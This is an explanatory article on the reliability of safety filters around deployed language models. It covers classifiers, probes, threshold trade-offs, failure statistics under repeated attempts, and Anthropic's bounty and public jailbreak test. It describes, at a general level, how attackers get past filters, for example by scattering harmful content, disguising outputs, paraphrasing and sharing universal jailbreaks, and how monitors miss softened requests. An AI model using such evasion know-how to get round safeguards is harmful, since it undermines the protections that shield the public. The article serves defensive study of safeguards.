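# Can safety filters on deployed AI models be made reliable against users who look for gaps?

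## What is a safety filter, and what would make one reliable?

A safety filter is the part of an AI service that decides whether to block a user's request or the model's answer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies put filters around large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because knowledge that helps a chemist or a network administrator can also help a poisoner or a hacker. Filters are one kind of safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* defines safeguards as technical interventions that keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions from an AI system. Developers also act against users themselves, for example by closing their accounts.

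Filters of this kind protect only models that people reach through a developer's website, app or programming interface. Someone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on their own machine without the developer's filters. They can also alter the weights until the model stops refusing. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's attacks on leading models, Davies (2025) therefore treated every guardrail on such a model as removable.

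### The path of one request

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help purifying a restricted chemical. The model can consider the whole conversation, but its decision depends heavily on wording. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and prepared three versions of each, which had the same aim but differed in how directly they asked. Karne submitted each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. The model complied at least once with 12 of the most direct versions and 340 of the most indirect ones.

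Developers are strengthening this layer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attacks seeking help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The model still did not refuse about one in twelve, which is why it has other layers of protection around it.

The next one is a classifier, a model that scores text or another model's internal state for harmfulness and blocks anything above a threshold. An input classifier scores only the request, before the user receives any answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers invited by Anthropic could get past an input classifier by scattering the harmful content through harmless material.

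An output classifier checks an answer while the model is still writing it, because chatbots send answers out in tokens (words or fragments of words) and users expect to read along. The classifier that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built for Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, estimates at each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, based on the part written so far. Once the estimate crosses a threshold, the service stops the stream, but it cannot take back what the user has already read. The rest of the system has to work too. In one test, a fault let out up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one participant's report looked like a complete break until the team traced it to that fault.

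Some answers look innocent to anyone who has not seen the question. A classifier that receives only the output will pass these, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input check with a classifier that scores the answer together with the request. (Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because it generates their training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.)

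Another layer monitors the model's internal state. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest version multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, averages over the tokens and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Because the model has to compute the activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google now uses such probes in its products. Probes are less reliable on unfamiliar input. Those the team trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until it redesigned them, and even the redesigned probes did not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

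The input classifier, the output classifier and the probe make up the safety filter, and a slower review follows it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 model, describes offline monitors that check conversations afterwards. These monitors can be larger and more accurate because nobody is waiting for a reply, but they cannot stop the answer that triggered them. They can, however, reveal a pattern of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company investigates repeated violations and may act against the account. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk. A user who sends a hundred variants of a forbidden request may therefore lose the account before finding one that works. Account review is weaker against someone who spreads the attempts over several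 accounts or several companies' products, and against someone who gets the answer on an early try.

Five layers of filtering are safer than one only if they fail on different requests. Karne tested this with seven monitors, four that classify text and three that read the model's internal state, each set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. Gemma refused 344 of the harmful requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. The best monitor missed 153 of these softer versions, and the worst missed 321. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict, because softer wording lowered both the model's internal reading of harm and the monitors' scores.

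Cunningham and colleagues got a more encouraging result on about 7,000 exchanges from red teaming (organised attempts to make safeguards fail, so that the developer can measure and fix the failures). A probe and a separate classifier gave conflicting scores often enough that averaging them stopped more attacks than either filter did alone. The most likely reason the results differ is that Anthropic had trained its filters for one narrow field and on disguised requests, while Karne's monitors were general-purpose. When Karne retrained one of them on indirect wordings, it caught 89% of the requests that the model would answer, up from 24%. Karne's paper is a single-author preprint on open models, and its numbers do not carry over to commercial systems, but it is still a good reason not to multiply the layers' failure rates together as if they were independent.

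### Where to put the threshold

Every classifier needs a cut-off, and any cut-off will block some harmless requests or let some harmful ones through. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier scores each request between 0 and 1.

| Block at or above | Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 99,900) | Share of all requests blocked |
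|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 50 | 0.11% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 500 | 0.58% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5,000 | 5.1% |

Lowering the blocking score from 0.9 to 0.5 blocks 35 more harmful requests, but it also blocks 4,950 more harmless ones, which are called false positives. Because harmful requests are rare, 98 of every 100 requests blocked at the lowest setting are harmless.

Real systems have covered a wider range than the table does. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues had outside attackers test refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which no business could accept. A later version, with better training data and new thresholds, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, the share of ordinary traffic that the filter blocks. The team set those thresholds by trying many combinations for the input and output classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most attacks while false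 positives stayed under fixed limits. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of both kinds of error, with the heaviest weight on false alarms on harmless traffic. The two kinds of error are especially hard to balance in their field, cybersecurity, because a request from someone attacking a network can look very much like one from the person defending it.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a classifier that gives harmful requests low scores. When Karne set the thresholds so that the text classifiers flagged 10% of ordinary prompts, a rate few services would accept, the classifiers still let through more than a third of the 344 softened requests.

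### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets past a model's safeguards, though people differ on which safeguards count. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, target only refusal training, with the production classifiers switched off. A jailbreak that succeeds in these tests might not work against the product.

Getting past a filter once usually does little to bring about the harms developers fear most. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists and concluded that most of the added risk from AI in biological, chemical and similar weapons would come through long processes that need repeated help. It worries about uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means available to them, so it does not design its strictest filters to hide single facts that anyone can look up.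 According to Sharma and colleagues, serious uplift for a non-expert would require detailed, specific answers to the great majority of the questions that come up along the way. The answers would also have to be correct every time, because a non-expert cannot tell a sound instruction from a plausible wrong one.

This is why universal jailbreaks are a concern. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable method that works on most of the harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues show why this matters with a project of several steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate of their most successful participant. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every one is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the method that works on the first step also works on the rest. The team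 offers the model only as an illustration, and a real attacker could retry a failed step, switch methods or make do with a partial answer.

The argument is also about novices. An isolated jailbreak may be quite useful to a trained chemist who is stuck at one point, since the chemist needs only one answer and can judge its quality. In computing, it may be quite useful even to a beginner, who can often check the model's work by running the code.

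Studies use different cut-offs for how many harmful requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, requires success on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of requests, but their headline test required answers to all eight target questions, with at least half the detail that an unfiltered model gives. A claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak is hard to interpret without the cut-off.

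### What "reliable" can mean

A developer can measure how a filter treats its customers by sampling ordinary traffic and counting refusals. Cunningham and colleagues did so for a month and found that their latest system would have refused 0.05% of requests. This is average-case performance, which is the right measure for customers but not for an adaptive attacker, someone who changes the attack in response to how the defence reacts. In the invented service above, a threshold of 0.5 stops 95 harmful requests in 100. If the five that get through share a feature, an attacker who works out what it is can send a hundred more like them, and the filter will stop almost none. Worst-case performance is how well the filter does against an attacker who searches for such gaps.

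A classifier can score well on a common measure and still miss many harmful requests. The measure is the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Karne found that this probability was 85% for Qwen3Guard, an open text classifier, on the indirect wordings. At its working threshold, Qwen3Guard flagged only 26% of the indirect requests that the model would answer.

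"Reliable" might mean that the filter never fails, no matter who attacks it or for how long. Anthropic does not claim this; Cunningham and colleagues write that "no defenses are perfectly robust". Testing alone could not establish it either, because testers who find no gap may have stopped too early.

A more modest promise is that the filter will not fail within a stated attacker budget. OpenAI tests refusal training this way, using automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*. The budget can also be in hours, which Davies uses as a rough measure, or in dollars, as on FAR.AI's leaderboard. There, a model that survives has a minimum price for the attacks tried, which FAR.AI says is "not a certificate of safety". The value of such a promise depends on its terms. Anthropic's standard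 asks for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability, but that phrase includes no figure for persistence. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers begin any evaluation by stating the requirements their safeguards should satisfy.

In the remaining sense, a filter is reliable if its failures are rare enough for the expected harm to be acceptable. Expected harm is roughly the number of people who try, times the chance that each gets through, times the chance that the model's help then enables an attack that would otherwise have failed, times the damage. Anthropic's policy uses this sense when it commits the company to keeping risks "below acceptable levels", and so does anyone who argues against rejecting a good filter because it is imperfect. All four factors are hard to measure, and where an attack could kill many thousands of people, a small error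 in the other three can change whether the expected harm is acceptable.

An attacker budget also does not translate directly into expected harm, because it measures the resources needed to discover a jailbreak, and copying a published one takes almost none. Anthropic works with outside firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

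## How many attempts does it take before a filter fails?

An attacker whose request fails can send another one. The simplest estimate of what persistence achieves gives every attempt the same chance of success, p, and assumes that no attempt affects any other. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, all of n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With an invented p of one in a million, the numbers are:

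| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

When p is one in a million, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is close to n times p up to about 100,000 attempts, so making ten times as many attempts raises the chance about tenfold. Beyond that, the chance rises more slowly, because more of the successes come after the filter has already failed. At a million attempts, the expected number of successes is one, but there is still a 37% chance of none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) works through the same example but treats the expected number of successes as the chance of at least one, which overstates the chance of a failure.

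The formula uses the total number of attempts, regardless of who makes them. One person who uses a script to make a million attempts has a 63% chance of success. If 10,000 people make 100 attempts each, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is also 63%, although each person's chance is only 1 in 10,000.

Searching for a new jailbreak is often more like working on a problem than resending a request, so hours are a better unit than attempts. If a break takes an average of T hours of skilled work, and every hour has the same chance of producing one, then H hours of work, pooled over everyone who tries, succeed with probability 1 − exp(−H/T). (This is the first formula with each hour divided into very many tiny attempts.) For an invented T of 1,000 hours, 100 pooled hours succeed about 10% of the time, 1,000 hours 63% of the time and 10,000 hours nearly always. A break can come well before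 the average, since half of all searches would end within 693 hours and about one in 25 within the first 40.

### What a clean test can rule out

Developers don't know p, the filter's failure rate per attempt, before release, so they estimate it by testing. Even the result they hope for, no failures, is compatible with a range of failure rates. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which n test attempts would produce no failures only 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n.

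If a filter blocks all 1,000 harmful test requests, its failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%. If users then send a million such requests, as many as 3,000 could succeed. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer would need three million trials without a failure. The rule also applies to hours of testing. If the participants in a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for failures they find) spend 1,500 hours without breaking the filter, the developer can conclude only that a break takes at least about 500 hours on average.

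The n in this rule counts independent trials. If a program builds 10,000 test prompts from 20 templates, they may be closer to 20 independent trials than to 10,000. With n = 20, the rule's upper bound on the failure rate is 3/20, or 15%.

This limit applies even to very large tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent ChatGPT conversations, replaces the old model's last answer with one from the new model, and checks the new answer for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, but OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It also warns that a million-sample run would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The formula gives a 9.5% chance of seeing such a failure even once in a run of that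 size.

Forecasts can also be wrong for reasons other than sample size. The median forecast in that study was off by a factor of 1.5, but in the technical paper behind it, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that one behaviour was 21 times as common after GPT-5.4's release as they had predicted. They attribute most of that error to differences between the test environment and the live product. The 3/n bound doesn't account for such differences, because it covers only sampling error and assumes that the test requests resemble later ones.

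### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 999 times and answer it the next time. Another request may take a million attempts to get an answer. A test that sends each request once and records only whether the model refused can't distinguish these two requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this hidden difference to predict failures at a scale they have not tested. Their basic quantity is the elicitation probability, the chance that one given query, sampled once, produces the harmful behaviour. From it they build three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries:

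- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. It is roughly the strength of the best jailbreak in the batch.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query goes to the model once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the opening formula with a separate p for every query.

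A harmful answer can be likely across many queries even when the riskiest one is very unlikely to produce it. If 100,000 queries each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

All three measures depend on the few most dangerous queries, and a small test set will rarely contain a one-in-100,000 query. The team therefore extrapolates using what it calls the Gumbel-tail method. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test set and fits a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. To forecast the worst query among n, it sets S to 1/n, reads the score off the extended line and converts it back into a probability.

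Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, or 10^−4, and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. Extending the line assumes that it will shrink by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10^−2.25, about 1 in 180, for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10^−1.69, about 1 in 49, for the worst of 100,000. A developer who had seen nothing worse than 1 in 1,000 in testing would therefore expect a much more effective query at deployment.

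The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many kinds of data, the largest values in big samples follow one of three families of distribution. In one of these, the Gumbel family, log S falls in a straight line far out in the tail. Elicitation probabilities are not guaranteed to belong to this family. Jones and colleagues argue that they do, by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, and then rely on experiments.

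The main experiment used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each question, all from the same instructions. The researchers ran the queries on two Claude models and on the versions of both from before their chat and safety training. To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of sampling answers. They then used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk, and compared the forecasts with the actual values. The comparison method, a log-normal baseline, fitted a bell curve to all the scores and extrapolated from it.

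| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel-tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency (from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the developer false confidence.

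But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of those misses must involve very small probabilities, because the average error in the probabilities themselves stayed below 0.02. The team acknowledges that a method fitting a line to ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the test set. Increasing the test set from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error by 0.68.

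The probability of one fixed sentence is also a poor estimate of the probability of useful help, which a model can phrase in many ways. In the experiment most relevant to jailbreaks, which was also the smallest, the team sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts for deployments of up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5. In cases where no test query succeeded more than half the time but some deployment query did, the method predicted the change 75% of the time.

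A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), reuses the forecast and trains AI agents so that their worst cases are easier to predict. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies methods for simulating rare events to the same problem, which is that some failures are too unlikely to appear in testing but will still occur once the public uses a model.

Measuring rare failures is hard for everyone because it takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduced the number needed by using importance sampling. They alter a model's internal state so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, they can estimate the probability of a harmful answer even when it is around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot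 use it on commercial systems.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare model behaviour by splitting a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If each step keeps the worst tenth of the prompts and searches around them, six steps reach one in a million. The method requires only the ability to send prompts, and they have tested it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. So far they have measured wasteful behaviour, such as extremely long answers, but not misuse. Their probabilities also refer to an artificial collection of prompts, and they warn against reading them as rates for real use.

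### One failure rate does not fit every request

Angell and colleagues also generated 10,000 answers to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests from a public test set. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered each request once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, another open model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. None of the requests used a jailbreak, and the models ran without a separate filter.

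An automated judge scored those answers, and a judge's mistakes accumulate just as a model's do. If it wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, then with 10,000 answers per request it will make that mistake at least once for 63% of requests. The 74% could therefore be too high. Human reading gives some support for the general pattern. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that people who checked 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful goals found at least one success for about 42% of the goals, again without a prompt designed as an attack. Automated scoring of the same answers gave sharply different rates depending on the procedure.

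The gap between 74% and 100% after so many attempts shows that requests differ widely in how likely they are to get an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers half of a set of harmful questions once in 50 tries and never answers the other half. The average p is then 1%, so the formula predicts that 500 tries per question will get answers to 99% of the questions, when the true figure is 50%.

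Giving each request its own p does not solve the problem if the p comes from a small test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran three automated attack tools on 159 harmful requests, against Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. They made 100 attempts per request and tried to predict how many requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Using each request's observed success rate in 1 − (1 − p)^1000 gave an average error of 12.04 percentage points, and the prediction was never too high. This is because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a p of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed, although 100 straight failures are consistent with a p of 3%.

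Feng and colleagues instead assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit the curve to the counts of successes. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α comes from the fit. If α is 0.3, for instance, ten times as many attempts halve the unbroken share. This method cut the average error to 1.66 points. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, 93% of requests were broken, compared with predictions of 77% from the simple calculation and 89% from the fitted curve.

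The fit applies only to one attack, one model and one set of requests. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A test with one attempt per request can therefore rank attacks or models in the wrong order. Llama-3.1-8B looked at least as safe as Qwen2.5-7B on a single answer but less safe after 1,000 answers.

A strong attack can make the share of unbroken requests shrink exponentially with repeated attempts, instead of slowly as in the N^−α rule. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) traces the difference to the safest requests in a set. If some of them are almost perfectly safe, they withstand a very large number of attempts, and the unbroken share shrinks slowly. If the attack gives even the safest request some fixed chance of failing on each attempt, the share shrinks exponentially.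 Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, followed the exponential pattern under attack, with its safest requests reduced to about a 90% chance of a safe answer per attempt. At that rate, a request has only a 0.5% chance of getting a safe answer on all of 50 attempts. A stronger commercial model followed the slower pattern under the same kind of attack.

### Attackers who learn and share

Real attempts depend on one another. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so an attacker gains nothing by resending a request that an input classifier has blocked. Repetition helps only if something varies, such as the wording or the model's randomly drawn answer. Attempts that use the same method can also succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a method defeats a filter every time and a 99% chance that it never does. A thousand tries then have a 1% chance of producing any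 success, compared with 99.996% if each try had an independent 1% chance. But if the method does work, the attacker can keep using it.

Adaptive attackers also learn from each attempt, and small changes in wording can have very large effects. Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, the chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective paraphrase. Five attempts at 19% have a 65% chance of at least one success, compared with 0.1% for 1,000 attempts at one in a million. An attacker does not know in advance which paraphrase is best, but trying all 25 takes minutes.

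The forecasts don't cover this kind of search. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, and they did not study adaptive attackers. If their method forecasts that the worst of 90,000 machine-written queries will succeed once in 10,000 tries, that forecast applies only to more queries of the same kind. An adaptive attacker could succeed more often. The forecasts are more useful for predicting misuse by the many people who try without much ingenuity, and for spotting a weak model early, since a high forecast means the model is vulnerable even to attackers who don't adapt.

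The formula for pooled hours has a similar weakness, because it gives the 900th hour of a search the same chance of success as the first. Suppose instead that understanding builds up, so that the chance per hour grows in proportion to the hours already spent, while the average time to success, T, stays at 1,000 hours. One person who searches for H hours then succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−(π/4)(H/T)²). The chance of success within the first 100 hours falls from 10% to 0.8%, but the chance within 2,000 hours rises from 86% to 96%.

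If people learn as they search, it also matters how they divide the hours. In the simple formula, 1,000 people who work for one hour each have the same 63% chance as one person who works for 1,000 hours. In the learning version, the one person has a 54% chance, while the 1,000 people have a combined chance of 0.08% if they never talk to each other. If they publish their notes and each continues where the last one stopped, the chance goes back up to 54%. Both versions are invented, and real searches probably fall somewhere between them. But they show why a large total of clean testing hours, if it comes from many short efforts by separate testers, may give a developer little evidence about one long effort, or about a forum whose members build on each other's partial results.

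Skill matters as much as time. In a hypothetical test, 1,000 people each spend ten hours trying to break a filter. The average time to find a break is 100,000 hours for 990 of them and 100 hours for the other ten, who are experts. Together they have a 67% chance of finding a break. Without the experts, the chance falls to 9%, although the total effort drops by only 1%. A test that happened not to recruit such people would make the filter look far stronger than it is.

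The largest correction is for the sharing of finished jailbreaks, which none of the forecasting studies models. Suppose 1,000 people want harmful help and each has a 1% chance of getting past the filter alone. If they keep their methods to themselves, about ten will succeed. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.996%, and if that person publishes a method that anyone can copy, all 1,000 could get through. The expected number of successful attackers would then rise by at most a hundredfold, with no change in the filter or in the typical attacker's skill. The actual increase would be smaller because some people will never see the method, some will fail to make it work, and others will try it only after the developer has blocked it.

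## How do the strongest filters work, what do they cost, and how did they hold up?

Anthropic built its constitutional classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks. It has published how it trains the classifiers, how much computation they add, and how often paid attackers got past four versions of them.

### From written rules to a trained filter

The constitution that gives the classifiers their name is an ordinary text document. In its announcement of the method, Anthropic says, for example, that the filter should allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas. The constitution for chemical weapons also lists help with counterfeiting and computer viruses as content to allow. That filter targets only chemical weapons, so other safeguards have to handle other harmful requests.

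A language model then writes the training examples. Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only version of Claude, which Anthropic trained to assist but not to refuse. It wrote requests for the categories in the constitution and then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removed any refusals among the answers. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the constitution and generate new examples without first collecting real conversations about it.

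Attackers disguise their requests, so the training examples must include disguised ones. The team translated its examples into other languages, reworded them, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks and combined these changes. It also gave a model descriptions of known attack techniques and had it write new attacks. Sharma and colleagues advise checking that such attacks get harmful answers from a helpful-only model, because training on weak ones can make the classifier worse. Contractors supplied harmless requests to keep false positives down. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of disguise each generally raised the share of attacks caught at a fixed rate of false positives.

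The output classifier is a language model with an added component that produces a number, z, at every token. A standard function, σ, turns z into a score between 0 and 1. Each training example has only one label, for the whole answer, but the classifier has to score the answer before it is complete. The team therefore trains it by comparing the score at every token with the label of the finished answer and adding up the errors.

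In use, the score that matters is the highest one so far, because a stopped answer does not start again. If the scores at three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, a service with a threshold of 0.6 stops at the second token, whatever the third would have scored. Training on this running maximum from the start would match how the service works, but then only the highest-scoring token in each answer gets corrected, and learning can become unstable. Sharma and colleagues blend the two scores:

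p(t) = (1 − ω) × σ(z(t)) + ω × (highest σ(z) up to token t)

The weight ω starts at 0, so that every token contributes its own correction, and rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training.

To check whether the service stops answers early enough, the team ran about 10,000 jailbreak attempts through a later version of the system, which blocked 96.7% of them. The team then took each answer that the output classifier had caught and kept only the text up to the token where the stream would have stopped. That text was already harmful in 117 cases, about 1.2% of all attempts.

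### The first bounty

Anthropic had outsiders attack a prototype filter that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It received 800 applications, invited 405 people and counted 183 as active. For two months, participants tried to make a guarded Claude model answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs and adjusted it using participants' self-reported hours, which may make it too high.

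The team defined a universal jailbreak as a single report that answered all ten questions with at least half the detail a helpful-only model gives. None of the 113 reports met that standard, but nine answered more than six questions. The software developer Simon Willison objected at the time that a method that works on only some of the questions also reveals a concerning gap. All nine reports could count as universal jailbreaks under the majority cut-off in Cunningham and colleagues' definition.

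Those nine reports were probably less dangerous than they look. When Sharma and colleagues read the highest-scoring ones, they found that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than beaten the filter. Some had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others had obtained very long answers that scored points through length. When the team required as much detail as the helpful-only model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six across all their reports. This result is encouraging for the filter, but it also means that some of the 4,720 hours went into gaming the grader, so the filter was tested less heavily than that total suggests.

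To find out which layer did the work, the team replayed a random tenth of the participants' requests against different set-ups. The requests succeeded about 16% of the time against the helpful-only model and 14% against a model with refusal training. An input classifier cut that to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. (The first figure is so low probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the question in order to slip it through.)

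All of this applies to the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A filter that strict can stop attacks more easily because it can block anything remotely suspicious.

The later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few for the increase to be statistically significant. But it covered only chemical weapons, and a filter that covers more subjects will usually block more harmless requests. When the team applied its improved methods to the broader constitution from the bounty, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. The later version's headline results come from automated attacks. Claude refused over 95% of the attacks that the team had kept out of training when it had the new classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

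The later version also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from 1,000 real conversations, in which the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600. Roughly 97% of the text the two classifiers processed was therefore input, such as earlier messages and pasted documents. Processing all of it with a second language model is expensive, even when that model is fairly small.

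### The public test of February 2025

Anthropic then opened a system guarded by the classifiers to anyone who wanted to attack it, from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's own account, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. For five days nobody got through all eight questions. On the sixth and seventh days four participants did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It called another method borderline, because the participant had to feed in parts of one answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The remaining two participants got detailed answers to everything, but with methods that did not meet the contest's definition of universal. (A 2026 summary by Anthropic mentions a bug bounty in which one universal jailbreak turned up. That description fits the public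 test and not the bounty with 405 invitations.)

The distinction between these four people matters less for harm than for the prize, because someone who wants eight answers can use several methods to get them. For that person, the relevant result is that four participants succeeded within a week.

All four successes came in the last two of the seven days, which suggests that the attackers were learning. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance of all four coming in the last two would have been (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. Prize money may also have drawn in more serious attackers. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to answer all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

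The results of the public test and the bounty are more compatible than they seem. The one success in the public test most simply suggests that a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours on average. At that rate, the bounty's 4,720 hours would still produce none about 28% of the time. One success is far too few to estimate the average reliably, and the two tests used different questions and rules. Still, a filter could get through the bounty unbroken even if a public contest could break it in a week.

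Anthropic gives two reasons why a real attacker would have a harder time than the participants did. First, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. This reason applies less to trained chemists, who have less need of a grader. Second, the company left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a live product it could watch for users who keep setting off the filter and fix the weakness they are exploiting.

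### How the 2026 version works

Attackers got past the separate input and output classifiers by scattering their requests or disguising the model's answers, but these tricks also made the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, where it normally scored 74.2%. Under two such attacks, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive worse advice. However, the gap between the two scores worried the team because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

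The team's exchange classifier, which replaces the input classifier, checks the request first and then the request and answer together, a batch of tokens at a time. It needed no new training method because the existing input classifier already did this job well. But it is larger than the old output classifier, and using it to check answers increased the filter's computation by half.

To reduce compute, the team put a lighter classifier in front of the stronger one. It checks every exchange and passes on only those it flags. Because a flag at this stage leads only to a second check, frequent false alarms are acceptable. Suppose the strong classifier uses three units of compute per exchange and the lighter one uses one, which is about the ratio in the paper. If the lighter one flags 10% of exchanges, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units per exchange, compared with 3 for sending everything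 to the strong classifier.

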